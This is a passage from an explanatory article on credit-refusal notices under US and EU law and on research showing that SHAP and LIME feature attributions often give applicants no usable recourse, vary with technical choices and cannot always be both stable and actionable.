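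The CFPB had also issued two circulars on these notices, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and one about the proper use of its sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The bureau said the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but it does not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using them in litigation.

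Lenders must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from Regulation B. A passage of the regulation quoted by Compliance Alliance prohibits them from ticking the closest reason on a sample form when it was not the actual reason. The commentary does not exempt lenders whose models are hard to explain.

The CFPB has since changed other parts of Regulation B. Two organisations sued over three of the changes on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a partisan account by a writer for the plaintiffs' lawyers. None of the three changes concerns the notices.

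### European rules on automated decisions

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract of 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

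The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far the result would have differed with different data. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

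The words "could be appropriate" do not create a duty to provide counterfactuals, and the Austrian court still had to decide what this customer should receive. An expert it had appointed wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. Those intervals would be useful to someone planning a change. If all incomes between 1,500 and 2,000 euros a month earned the same points, a person on 1,600 would know that a raise to 1,900 would add no points.

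However, the Court's suggestion also covers data that a person cannot change. The expert's examples of the data behind the score include date of birth and sex, and a company could truthfully tell a customer that she would have passed if she had been older.

The right can also apply against the agencies that calculate credit scores. The law firm Arthur Cox cites a 2023 ruling in which the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

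Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. It is less clear whether applicants can use the right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the duties attached to such systems, until 2 December 2027 for those that evaluate creditworthiness. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. For now, a refused applicant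 can rely more confidently on the GDPR.

### Scoring features by the changes that work

Cheon and colleagues propose replacing attributions in these notices with a responsiveness score. For each feature, they consider all the versions of an applicant's record that the applicant could reach by changing that feature, including anything that changes automatically as a result. These are the feature's reachable points. The score is the share of them that the model approves:

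responsiveness of feature j = approved reachable points for j / all reachable points for j

The model would approve the person with three loans if they had two or none, but not if they had one. Changing the number of loans leads to three reachable points, two of which bring approval, so that feature scores 2/3. If adding a guarantor would also bring approval, that feature scores 1. Age has no reachable points, so it scores 0.

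To find the reachable points, someone has to write down what can change and how. Cheon and colleagues turn these statements into equations. For a feature with a limited number of values, a solver takes each value in turn and looks for a complete record that satisfies every equation. It saves that record, excludes it and searches again until it has found them all. For continuous features, the program draws random changes and discards the impossible ones until it has enough. The model is then run on each saved record. This works with any model, and the same records can be reused for several models.

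When the program relies on random draws, it can miss a change that works. Cheon and colleagues used 500 draws per feature. If 1 per cent of a feature's reachable points would lead to approval, the chance that all 500 draws miss them is about 0.7 per cent.

If every feature scores 0, either the prediction is fixed or the applicant needs to change several features together. Cheon and colleagues recommend treating these cases differently. If the prediction is fixed, the lender could withhold the usual explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator. If the applicant needs to change several features together, the lender could add a warning that changing one will not be enough.

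Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret, because the formula treats every reachable value as equally likely. The toy lender described earlier would approve an applicant on 40,000 if their income rose to 64,000. If incomes from 0 to 100,000 count as reachable, income scores 0.36. If the range extends to 200,000, it scores 0.68, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

Cheon and colleagues also describe the score as an upper bound when the constraints are loose. They are right about whether any change works, since tighter constraints cannot create new options, but the share of changes that work can rise. If the person with three loans could afford to pay off only one, the only point they could reach would be two loans, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1. The main results are unaffected because they depend only on whether a score is above 0.

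### How many lists contained a useful feature

Cheon and colleagues ran their experiments on three public datasets. HELOC, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition in 2018, contains applications for loans secured on people's homes. It had 5,842 applications after they removed incomplete records. German Credit, from 1994, has 1,000 applicants, and Give Me Some Credit has 120,268 borrowers. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), a random forest and an XGBoost model, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores for each person the model refused.

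The logistic regression rejected 56.1 per cent of the HELOC applicants. Of those, 41.0 per cent could have been approved by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent would have had to change two or more together, and 22.2 per cent could not have changed the prediction. A method that picks out single features could therefore have helped at most 41.0 per cent of the rejected applicants.

The share of refused people with fixed predictions depended heavily on the model. On HELOC, it was 31.3 per cent for the random forest and 53.1 per cent for XGBoost. Yet the three models refused similar numbers of people and were almost equally accurate. On a standard measure (the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a bad one), they scored between 0.785 and 0.790 on new data. By choosing among the three, a lender could have more than halved the share of refused applicants who had no way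 to succeed, with almost no loss of accuracy.

With the logistic regression, 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists and 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists given to refused applicants contained no responsive feature. These figures overstate how often the scores fail, because they include the 59 per cent of applicants who had no such feature. Among the 41 per cent whom one change could have helped, SHAP lists included a responsive feature for 55 per cent (22.7 / 41.0) and LIME lists for 18 per cent (7.3 / 41.0).

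The table gives the same calculation for all nine combinations of dataset and model. In the last column, SHAP's selection was limited to features that Cheon and colleagues classed as changeable.

| Dataset | Model | Refused people whom one change could help | Of these, SHAP list had a useful feature | LIME list had a useful feature | SHAP list, changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
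| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 55% | 18% | 72% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.7% | 69% | 43% | 74% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 70% | 27% | 81% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 0% | 11% | 47% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 48.0% | 23% | 0% | 74% |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 1% | 0% | 48% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 73% | 48% | 92% |
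| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 93.2% | 79% | 47% | 85% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 75% | 77% | 91% |

On the two larger datasets, SHAP lists included at least one useful feature for between 55 and 79 per cent of the people who could have used one. That is well short of what an applicant would hope for, but clearly better than chance. LIME's rate on HELOC was 18 per cent, which is no better than chance. The HELOC data have 43 features, and applicants who could succeed with one change had a little over two responsive features on average, so four features picked at random would include at least one of them about 20 per cent of the time.

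A common suggestion is to remove unchangeable features before making the list. On HELOC, this raised the share of all refused applicants with a useful SHAP list only from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent. On German Credit, it raised the share from 0 to 34.9 per cent. The gain was probably larger there because there were more features to remove. Applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features in German Credit, compared with 31 of the 43 in HELOC.

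Even the improved German figure amounts to only 47 per cent of the people whom one change could help. Four features picked at random from the nine would have included a useful one for at least 58 per cent of them. One likely reason is that a feature can be changeable in general but not for a particular person, as when someone already has a guarantor and so cannot gain by finding one.

Lists with a useful feature usually contained useless ones as well. No SHAP list for the logistic regression or XGBoost models consisted entirely of responsive features, partly because Cheon and colleagues always filled all four places on these lists, although most applicants had fewer than four features that would work. They left spare places empty on their own lists, which averaged 2.3 features on HELOC. Every feature on those lists was necessarily responsive, because they chose the features by the same measure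 they used to judge the lists.

A list can do the most harm when the prediction is fixed. One SHAP list for a HELOC applicant with a fixed prediction included the average age of their accounts and the share of their credit limit in use. No improvement to either would have led to approval, although both look like things a person could work on.

### Right feature, wrong amount

In a second experiment, Cheon and colleagues kept the original numbers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset instead of grouping them into ranges. They trained another XGBoost model, which rejected 23,459 people, and checked how far and in which direction each feature had to change.

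One refused applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had cut this to below 50.4 per cent, or to between 65.1 and 67.7 per cent. Cutting it to 66 per cent would therefore have got them the loan, but cutting it further, to 55 per cent, would not. A notice that listed only credit use would not show these ranges.

Income appeared in 48.1 per cent of SHAP lists, but changing it alone could have brought approval in only 20.6 per cent of those. In 10.7 per cent of cases, the applicant would have had to earn less. One person who earned 4,100 dollars a month could get the loan only by earning at least 581 dollars less. Overall, fewer than 7 per cent of the lists contained even one feature that led to approval when changed in the expected direction and continued to do so beyond some threshold. No list consisted entirely of such features.

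Some of this strange behaviour probably occurs because the model learned noise. Its accuracy was 0.937 on its training data but 0.830 on new data, which suggests that the narrow window around 66 per cent reflects a few borrowers in the training data rather than a real pattern. A lender can avoid such gaps by requiring the model's output to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Cheon and colleagues mention logistic regression as one way to do this. This requirement would make the direction and the threshold easier to explain, but the HELOC results for logistic regression show that it would not by itself make SHAP choose the right features.

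The income finding has another possible explanation. The dataset includes each borrower's debt ratio, their monthly debt payments divided by their monthly income. Cheon and colleagues' constraints let income change while the debt ratio stays the same. If someone's income falls and their ratio stays the same, their debt payments must have fallen too. So some of the people who seemed to need a lower income may have needed lower debt payments instead.

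### What counts as a change

All these figures depend on decisions about what an applicant can change. Cheon and colleagues tried to include only limits that nobody would dispute, and they acknowledge that individuals may face others, so their estimates of how many people could succeed are optimistic in that respect. In the HELOC dataset, for example, the average age of a person's accounts counts as changeable because it can increase, but raising it from under three years to over seven could take years.

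Other choices in the experiment may make the lists look worse than they are. It treats the size and length of the loan in German Credit as unchangeable, but applicants can often ask to borrow less or repay over a different period. If SHAP listed the loan amount and a smaller loan would have been approved, the experiment would still have recorded a failure. This could explain some of SHAP's very low rates on that dataset.

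The results also depend on how the datasets were prepared. Cheon and colleagues replaced most numbers with yes-or-no questions, such as whether monthly income is at least 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 dollars, so that they could count every reachable point exactly. Each question is a separate feature, so a list of four might contain three income thresholds, which a real lender would probably merge into one reason. Their plots also rank features by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. If they built the lists the same way, some of the four features may have counted in the applicant's favour, and a lender could hardly give those as reasons for a refusal.

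The experiments did not use notices from real lenders or track what real applicants did next. The results are good evidence that top-scoring features and useful features often differ, but the exact percentages should not be applied to any particular lender.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion earlier, with a different test, in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They separate two things people might mean when they call a feature important. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone would change the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the decision, whatever happens to the other features.

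Their example is a model that gives a positive result when

0.4 × x_1 + 0.1 × x_2 + 0.1 × x_3 ≥ 0.5

and each x is 0 or 1. When all three are 1, the total is 0.6. Changing x_1 to 0 brings it down to 0.2 and reverses the result, so x_1 is necessary. Changing only x_2 or only x_3 leaves a total of 0.5, which still passes. But x_1 isn't sufficient either, because without the other two the total is only 0.4.

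For a refused applicant, necessity is close to responsiveness, except that it doesn't account for whether the person can make the change. Sufficiency identifies obstacles. For example, age is sufficient for a 65-year-old's refusal under the earlier model that never approves anyone aged 60 or over.

Mothilal and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME on income data, the German Credit data and LendingClub loans, using two programs that search for counterfactuals. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the programs change only that feature, and to measure its sufficiency, they let them change everything else. The top-ranked features often did badly on both tests. On the income and German data, the programs found more counterfactuals by leaving the top three features alone than by changing any of those three. That comparison is a little unfair to the top three, since leaving them alone gave the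 programs many more features to change. The sufficiency result is harder to dismiss, because the programs could easily reverse a decision without changing a feature that SHAP or LIME had ranked near the top.

They also examined a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. SHAP ranked demographic features as the most important, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and one of the counterfactual programs favoured information from triage. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than changing its first.

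In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions Made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han argue that a feature can contribute a lot to a model's prediction, which is what SHAP scores explain, without affecting the decision that follows. They define the explanation of a decision as a set of features that would change the decision if all of them changed, but not if only some did. For the lender who requires both a steady job and a deposit, the explanation given to an applicant with neither would list both, so the applicant would know to get both. In the 600-point example, card use would be one explanation and income another, and the applicant could choose which to change.

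### Notices as a check on errors and discrimination

A lender could reply that these notices were never meant only as advice. The Federal Reserve (1999), which was then responsible for Regulation B, said that they help some people identify and fix credit problems and may also help detect illegal discrimination. Cheon and colleagues list exposing discrimination, correcting wrong information and recourse as the three aims of the US rule, but test only recourse.

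The reply is strongest when the applicant's file contains an error. In all three of their datasets, a record of late payments counts as unchangeable, so a list gets no credit for including it. But if a lender refuses someone who has never paid late and gives late payments as a reason, the applicant learns that the file is wrong and can have it corrected before applying again. A list restricted to responsive features would leave out late payments, so it would not alert the applicant to the error.

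It is weaker for discrimination, because a refused applicant sees only their own reasons and cannot tell whether the lender approved people of another race or sex with similar records. The theorem on guessing also implies that SHAP scores cannot reliably show how a model would respond if a feature changed. Cheon and colleagues argue that audits of the whole model are a better tool. Applicants may also have less use for such evidence than before. According to Rouzer, one of the changes to Regulation B that the plaintiffs are challenging removes the ban on lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

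The other purposes limit how lenders can use responsiveness scores. A US lender could not replace its reasons with a list of responsive features, because the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason. It also could not withhold the reasons from someone with a fixed prediction. But the rule that a lender need not explain how a factor counted still allows it to do so. The lender in the 600-point example could give credit history and missed payments as its main reasons, then add that it would have approved the loan if card use had been 30 per cent or less.

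## Why the scores shift, and why stable scores cannot always give advice

A person's scores can change even when nothing about the person has. A refused applicant could get a different list of reasons if the lender reruns LIME or SHAP, picks other background data, stores age in ranges instead of years, retrains the model or switches methods. A small change in the applicant's record can also alter the list more than seems reasonable. For an applicant who wants advice, it matters whether such a change is random error or reflects a real difference in what would get them approved.

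### Running the same method twice

LIME builds its scores from random samples, so two runs on the same person and model give slightly different results. Several papers documented this between 2018 and 2021, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists it among LIME's limitations. One way to measure this variation, used in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), is to run LIME several times and average the rank correlation over every pair of runs. An average of 1 means all runs put the features in the same order, and one near 0 means the orders are unrelated.

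In Patel's census experiment, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME, with its default of 5,000 samples, and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP also involves randomness because it tries only some of the possible subsets of features. As a share of all the scores, the score for age varied five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. But the top three features usually stayed the same with either method.

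The width of LIME's neighbourhood can matter much more. Suppose a model's output is f(x) = x³ − x and the case is at x = 0. If LIME's weighted samples form a bell curve around the case with standard deviation s, the slope of the fitted line is 3s² − 1. The score is therefore −0.25 when s = 0.5 and +2 when s = 1. Both scores reflect something true about the model, since raising x a little lowers the output, but raising it beyond 1 lifts the output above where it started. Both values are also exact, so taking more samples would bring LIME's estimates closer to them but would not remove the difference between them.

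According to *Green LIME* (2025), a strongly curved model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but choosing a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible without knowing the model's shape. People tend to use LIME when they don't know that shape. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear fit explained little more than half of the variation in the model's output around a typical person (a median R² of 0.545), so much of the model's behaviour in those neighbourhoods was nonlinear.

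*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys LIME's variants, including several that change the sampling, for example by replacing words with similar ones. This should make the altered texts more realistic, but each variant also adds another defensible set of scores for the same person.

### Drawing other background data

To save time, SHAP users often draw a small random sample of rows as background data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the person fixed and drew five backgrounds of 100 rows, a size SHAP's tutorials often use. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. The data have only ten features, few enough for KernelSHAP to try essentially every subset, so the change of background probably caused most of the difference.

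This was a bad case. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the same type of network kept its usual top feature in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. But even on German Credit, two runs for one applicant whom the model confidently refused shared none of their top three features. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The other listed savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. An applicant given the first list might ask to borrow less, while one given the second might start saving.

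The scores themselves moved very little. Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between whole lists of scores from pairs of runs, and it almost never exceeded their reference level for random scores. The order probably changed because several features had nearly equal scores, so a small shift could swap them.

They also tried replacing the random rows with a K-means summary, which groups similar rows and keeps one average row per group. The scores then changed much less between runs, but they often differed from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than their threshold in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random rows. A lender that chose its background data for steady scores would pick the summary, and would usually get a list further from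 the full-data result than random rows would give.

Even when all the data is used, someone has to decide which people belong in the background. Card use dropped off the list of reasons for the applicant with 580 points when the lender compared that applicant with people who had barely passed instead of with all applicants.

### Coding a feature differently

Before anyone trains or explains a model, someone decides how to represent each feature. Age can be a number of years or one of several ranges, and race can have eight categories or two. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how much this choice affects SHAP scores. For one person in US census data, age had the largest score when it was a number of years, but the fifth largest after they sorted ages into twelve ranges, even though the model was the same. When they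 also retrained the model on the age ranges, the rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. The data have only eight features, but a move of 20 places is possible because each category of a feature such as race has its own column and score.

A company could exploit this to hide discrimination. On data about public health insurance, Hwang and colleagues reduced the importance score for race to nearly zero by merging White and Black people into one category. The scores still added up to the model's original decision for about 98 per cent of people, so an auditor who checked only these totals would have seen nothing wrong.

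Patel compared SHAP and LIME on the same 120 people and measured each change in score against the method's own random variation. The census model stayed the same, but Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its range, using three, five or ten ranges and two ways of drawing them, which gave six versions. SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its random variation across the six. LIME's score for age changed by more than its random variation in only two versions, both with three ranges. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people.

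The factor of 59 is so large mainly because SHAP's random variation was tiny. The median change behind it was about two percentage points of probability, and the top three features usually stayed the same. This is much milder than a fall of 20 places, probably in large part because Patel gave each feature a single score instead of one per category and reported typical changes instead of extreme ones.

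LIME's smaller response doesn't clearly make it better than SHAP. When rounding someone's age changes their prediction, their SHAP scores must change too, because they have to add up to the prediction minus a baseline. In LIME, the constant term of the fitted line can change instead. LIME's default binning is also a coding choice, and it reversed the sign of the toy applicant's income score.

### Retraining the model

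Two models with the same accuracy can rely on different features. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together so closely in a lender's past data that either predicts repayment equally well. One training run might produce a model that uses only income, and another a model that uses only savings. The two models would make the same decisions about past applicants, but SHAP would rank income first for one and savings first for the other. Each ranking would be right about its own model, but an applicant who earned more without saving more would get a higher score only if the lender was using the income model.

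In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this. When features are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair of features in order. If two equally good models rely on a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that orders the pair must either reverse between models or be wrong about one of them. A ranking can avoid both problems only by calling the pair a tie.

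They found this kind of instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They measured it in the overall SHAP ranking, which orders features by the average size of their scores over many people. In their idealised model of boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to pick gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of an equally useful feature, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much.

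Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores across at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1 per cent and leaves interchangeable features tied. The average helps a researcher who wants to know which features carry information, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one model decides their case. In the example with income and savings, both would get the same average score, whichever one the lender's model used.

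Individual explanations also differ between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared five types of model on 24 datasets, looking only at people for whom all five made the same prediction. In 35.4 per cent of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Tree-based models agreed more with each other (0.68 on average) than with logistic regression (0.42). For some US criminal defendants whom XGBoost and logistic regression both rated high-risk, prior convictions had the largest score in XGBoost and age had the largest in logistic regression.

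The same paper reports that XGBoost models retrained with different random seeds agreed perfectly. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the seeds probably had no effect and the retrained models were identical. This result therefore probably does not contradict Caraker and colleagues. Neural networks start from random weights, and 34.4 per cent of comparisons among them fell below 0.5.

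In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared sources of randomness in neural networks. They trained batches of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data or only in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They identified each network's top features with gradients and similar methods instead of LIME or SHAP. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top features the most.

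A lender that wants steadier SHAP scores could work on the model or on the background data. Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that retraining the model generally changed the scores more on small datasets, while redrawing the background data changed them more on large ones.

### Choosing another method

Different methods often give different answers, even for the same model and the same person. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into disagreements. They also compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on only seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for several defendants. On news articles, most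 pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words.

Krishna and colleagues ran each method until its scores settled, or with far more samples than usual, so random sampling explains little of the disagreement between methods. They disagree largely because they measure different things. That is why, for the applicant with 580 points, credit history scored −50 with SHAP and about +40 with unbinned LIME, with no error in either score. One interviewee had seen two methods give bankruptcy opposite signs for the same loan refusal, and found the refusal trustworthy with one sign but not the other.

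Two methods agree when they measure nearly the same thing. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP both score patches by hiding them, and Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two methods' scores.

Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence that their advice is useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them, which lets developers set the amount of disagreement. Two methods that measured distance from the average would agree completely about the applicant with 580 points, and both would give income a score of zero, even though a raise could win the loan.

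Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, treat disagreement as a reason to investigate. Their software displays the scores from two versions of SHAP and from LIME alongside if-then rules extracted from the model, so that an expert can see where they conflict. The rules may be the most useful part for advice because they contain the values at which a decision changes. In their own comparison, they rate attribution as only moderately actionable because it "shows what matters but not how".

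### What more computing can remove

More computing helps when a method randomly samples from a set it could in principle go through completely, such as LIME's altered copies, SHAP's subsets of features or the background rows. The error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In the census experiment, Patel would have needed about 26 times as many samples, or 130,000 per person, to bring LIME's variation down to KernelSHAP's level.

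Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, used data from intensive-care patients. They raised the background from 100 rows to 1,000 and repeated the calculation with 100 different draws at each size. For most features, the variance of the scores (the square of the typical error) fell by a factor of about ten or more, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. The overall ranking became stable more slowly. On a scale where 1 means neighbouring features came in the same order every time, agreement rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. Features near the top and bottom kept their places better than those in the middle.

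Which sample a lender enlarges also matters. In tests on models that rank search results, *RankingSHAP* (2024) reports that extra samples kept making the scores steadier when every run used the same background rows, but the improvement stalled when each run drew new ones.

More computing cannot settle how wide the neighbourhood should be, who belongs in the background, how to code age or which method to use, because the different scores are exact answers to different questions. When scores shift because of retraining, more computing sometimes helps. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models needed to put two features in a reliable order, which is about 2.71 × σ²/Δ², where Δ is the true gap between the features' average scores and σ is how much the gap varies from model to model. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. If the features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and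 no number of models will give a reliable order.

### Small changes in the person's record

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and they found that common methods did poorly by this standard. Later work showed that some methods can meet it. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, cite a 2021 proof that scores from SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, never jump when the input changes slightly.

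KernelSHAP takes every age in its filled-in rows from either the person or the background data, so rounding the ages in the finished rows gives the same result as rounding them beforehand. Coding age in ranges therefore amounts to explaining the same model for a person of a slightly different age, against a slightly different background. In Patel's experiment, which used ten equal ranges, no age moved by more than about four years, and the median change in SHAP's score for age was about a tenth of a percentage point. In this model, at least, small changes in age mostly led to small changes in the score.

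Smooth scores are not always what a person needs, though. If a lender refuses everyone under 21, applicants aged 20 and 21 should get quite different explanations.

### Why advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema and colleagues prove that scores sometimes cannot be both stable and useful as advice. They treat a list of scores as a direction to move in. A positive score means raising the feature, a negative score means lowering it, and the relative sizes of the scores determine how much to change each feature compared with the others. A person can move a distance of at most δ and wants a particular result, such as raising the model's output by at least τ.

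A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a change within a person's reach would work, its scores point towards such a change. Any change that works will do, and only the direction has to be right. If no change within reach works, the scores can be anything. A method is continuous if people who are similar enough always get similar scores.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. A method that gives everyone the same scores is continuous, and a method that picks any change that works and points to it is recourse sensitive. The theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, provided that some people have not yet reached the goal but could. For every such goal and every δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

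The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Raising x by the full 2 changes the output by

(x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4

which is at least 1 if x is −0.75 or more. Lowering x by 2 changes the output by 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 if x is 0.75 or less. A shorter move in the same direction never works where the full move fails. People below −0.75 can therefore succeed only by lowering x, so their score must be negative. People above 0.75 can succeed only by raising x, so their score must be positive. In between, either direction works.

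A continuous score that is negative at x = −1 and positive at x = 1 must pass through zero, which can happen only between −0.75 and 0.75. Either direction would work for everyone in that range, but a score of zero gives them no direction to move in. To avoid zero, the score has to jump from negative to positive.

SmoothGrad, which is continuous, gives this model a score of 2x and so fails at x = 0. Other continuous methods can fail for many more people. Fokkema and colleagues also consider f(x) = exp(−x²), which peaks at zero, and people who want to lower its output by a given factor. With a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at the peak. People far to the right of the peak would conclude that they should lower x, but this would move them toward the peak and increase the output. Only raising x would help them.

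Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this one does not require the scores to add up to a particular total, so it also applies to methods designed specifically for recourse. It still applies if a reader uses a continuous rule to convert the scores into directions, because the resulting directions are continuous too.

### Counterfactual explanations jump too

A counterfactual explanation that gives the nearest successful version of a case is recourse sensitive, so by the theorem its advice must sometimes change abruptly between similar cases. In an example from Fokkema and colleagues, a model with two features rejects everyone inside the circle of radius 1 around (0, 0) and accepts everyone else. The shortest way out is always straight outwards, so a person at (0.01, 0) should move to (1, 0), while an almost identical person at (−0.01, 0) should move in the opposite direction, to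 (−1, 0). For someone exactly at the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and whichever one the method picks will be far from the point it recommends to some close neighbour.

Exact ties like this are rare. But everybody near the centre has a close neighbour who gets very different advice, so the problem affects more people than just the person at the tie.

Lending models can produce the same effect. One model that Cheon and colleagues trained would have approved an applicant who used less than 50.4 per cent of their available credit, or between 65.1 and 67.7 per cent. If that applicant were using 57 per cent, the smallest change that would get them approved would be to pay off some debt, but at 59 per cent it would be to borrow more. This change in advice is correct for the model, even if the narrow upper range is only noise.

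### A rejected profile picture

Van Erven had trouble getting a website to accept his photo for a Dutch rail card and could not work out why. This inspired a test case in which a model computes the average brightness of the person and of the background, squares the difference and rejects the picture if the result is too low. Fokkema and colleagues explained two rejected pictures with LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods, which all give the same result for this model. Darkening the background would have got either picture accepted.

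For one picture, the gradient-based methods and LIME with its automatic division into patches correctly indicated that the person should be lighter and the background darker. For the other, no method helped, because each gave every pixel the same score, and lightening or darkening the whole picture evenly doesn't change the contrast. The score was zero for the gradient-based methods and automatic LIME, slightly negative for SHAP, and large and positive for LIME with hand-drawn patches.

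This is the x² example again, with x as the difference in brightness between the person and the background. The gradients were zero, so the two were equally bright and x was 0. The user could have lightened or darkened the person, but a method that averages or balances the two options recommends neither.

### When stable advice is possible

The conflict disappears if the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted cases stays inside it. Fokkema and colleagues prove that everyone then has exactly one nearest accepted case, which changes smoothly as the person's features change. An explanation that points to this case is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The proof assumes a continuous model and no limits on which features people can change. The accepted region of a linear model is convex, so both lenders with linear scoring rules could give stable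 advice, at least to applicants who could change every feature.

The temperature model |x| is curved, but it also allows good continuous advice if the patient's goal is a low enough risk. Suppose the goal is a risk of at most 0.2, which means a temperature between −0.2 and 0.2. A patient at 0.6 needs to come down by 0.4, and a patient at −0.6 needs to go up by 0.4. The recommended change shrinks smoothly to zero as either patient approaches the healthy range. SHAP's scores are also continuous here, but they are the same for both patients, so they can't show whether the temperature should go up or down.

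Fokkema and colleagues identify exactly which models allow both properties when people can change only one feature. Leaving aside people who already have what they want, it must be possible to advise some to raise the feature and the rest to lower it, with a gap between the two groups wherever they would otherwise meet. In the temperature example, the healthy patients fill the gap. In the x² example, everyone wants a change and can get one, so there is no gap.

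Few models that lenders or hospitals use are likely to have convex accepted regions, and adding one squared feature to a linear model can break the condition. Fokkema and colleagues argue that when the condition fails, recourse should take priority over stability. They also suggest two preliminary ways to change the task. One is to describe the case with more abstract features. For example, "increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture, although the user still has to work out how to do it.

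The other is to offer several options instead of one. In the x² example, people below −0.75 would get the option of lowering x, people above 0.75 would get the option of raising it, and everyone in between would get both. The options still change at the two boundaries, but people with nearly the same x always share at least one. The person whose picture had no contrast could choose whether to make the background darker or lighter.

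### Separating noise from correct jumps

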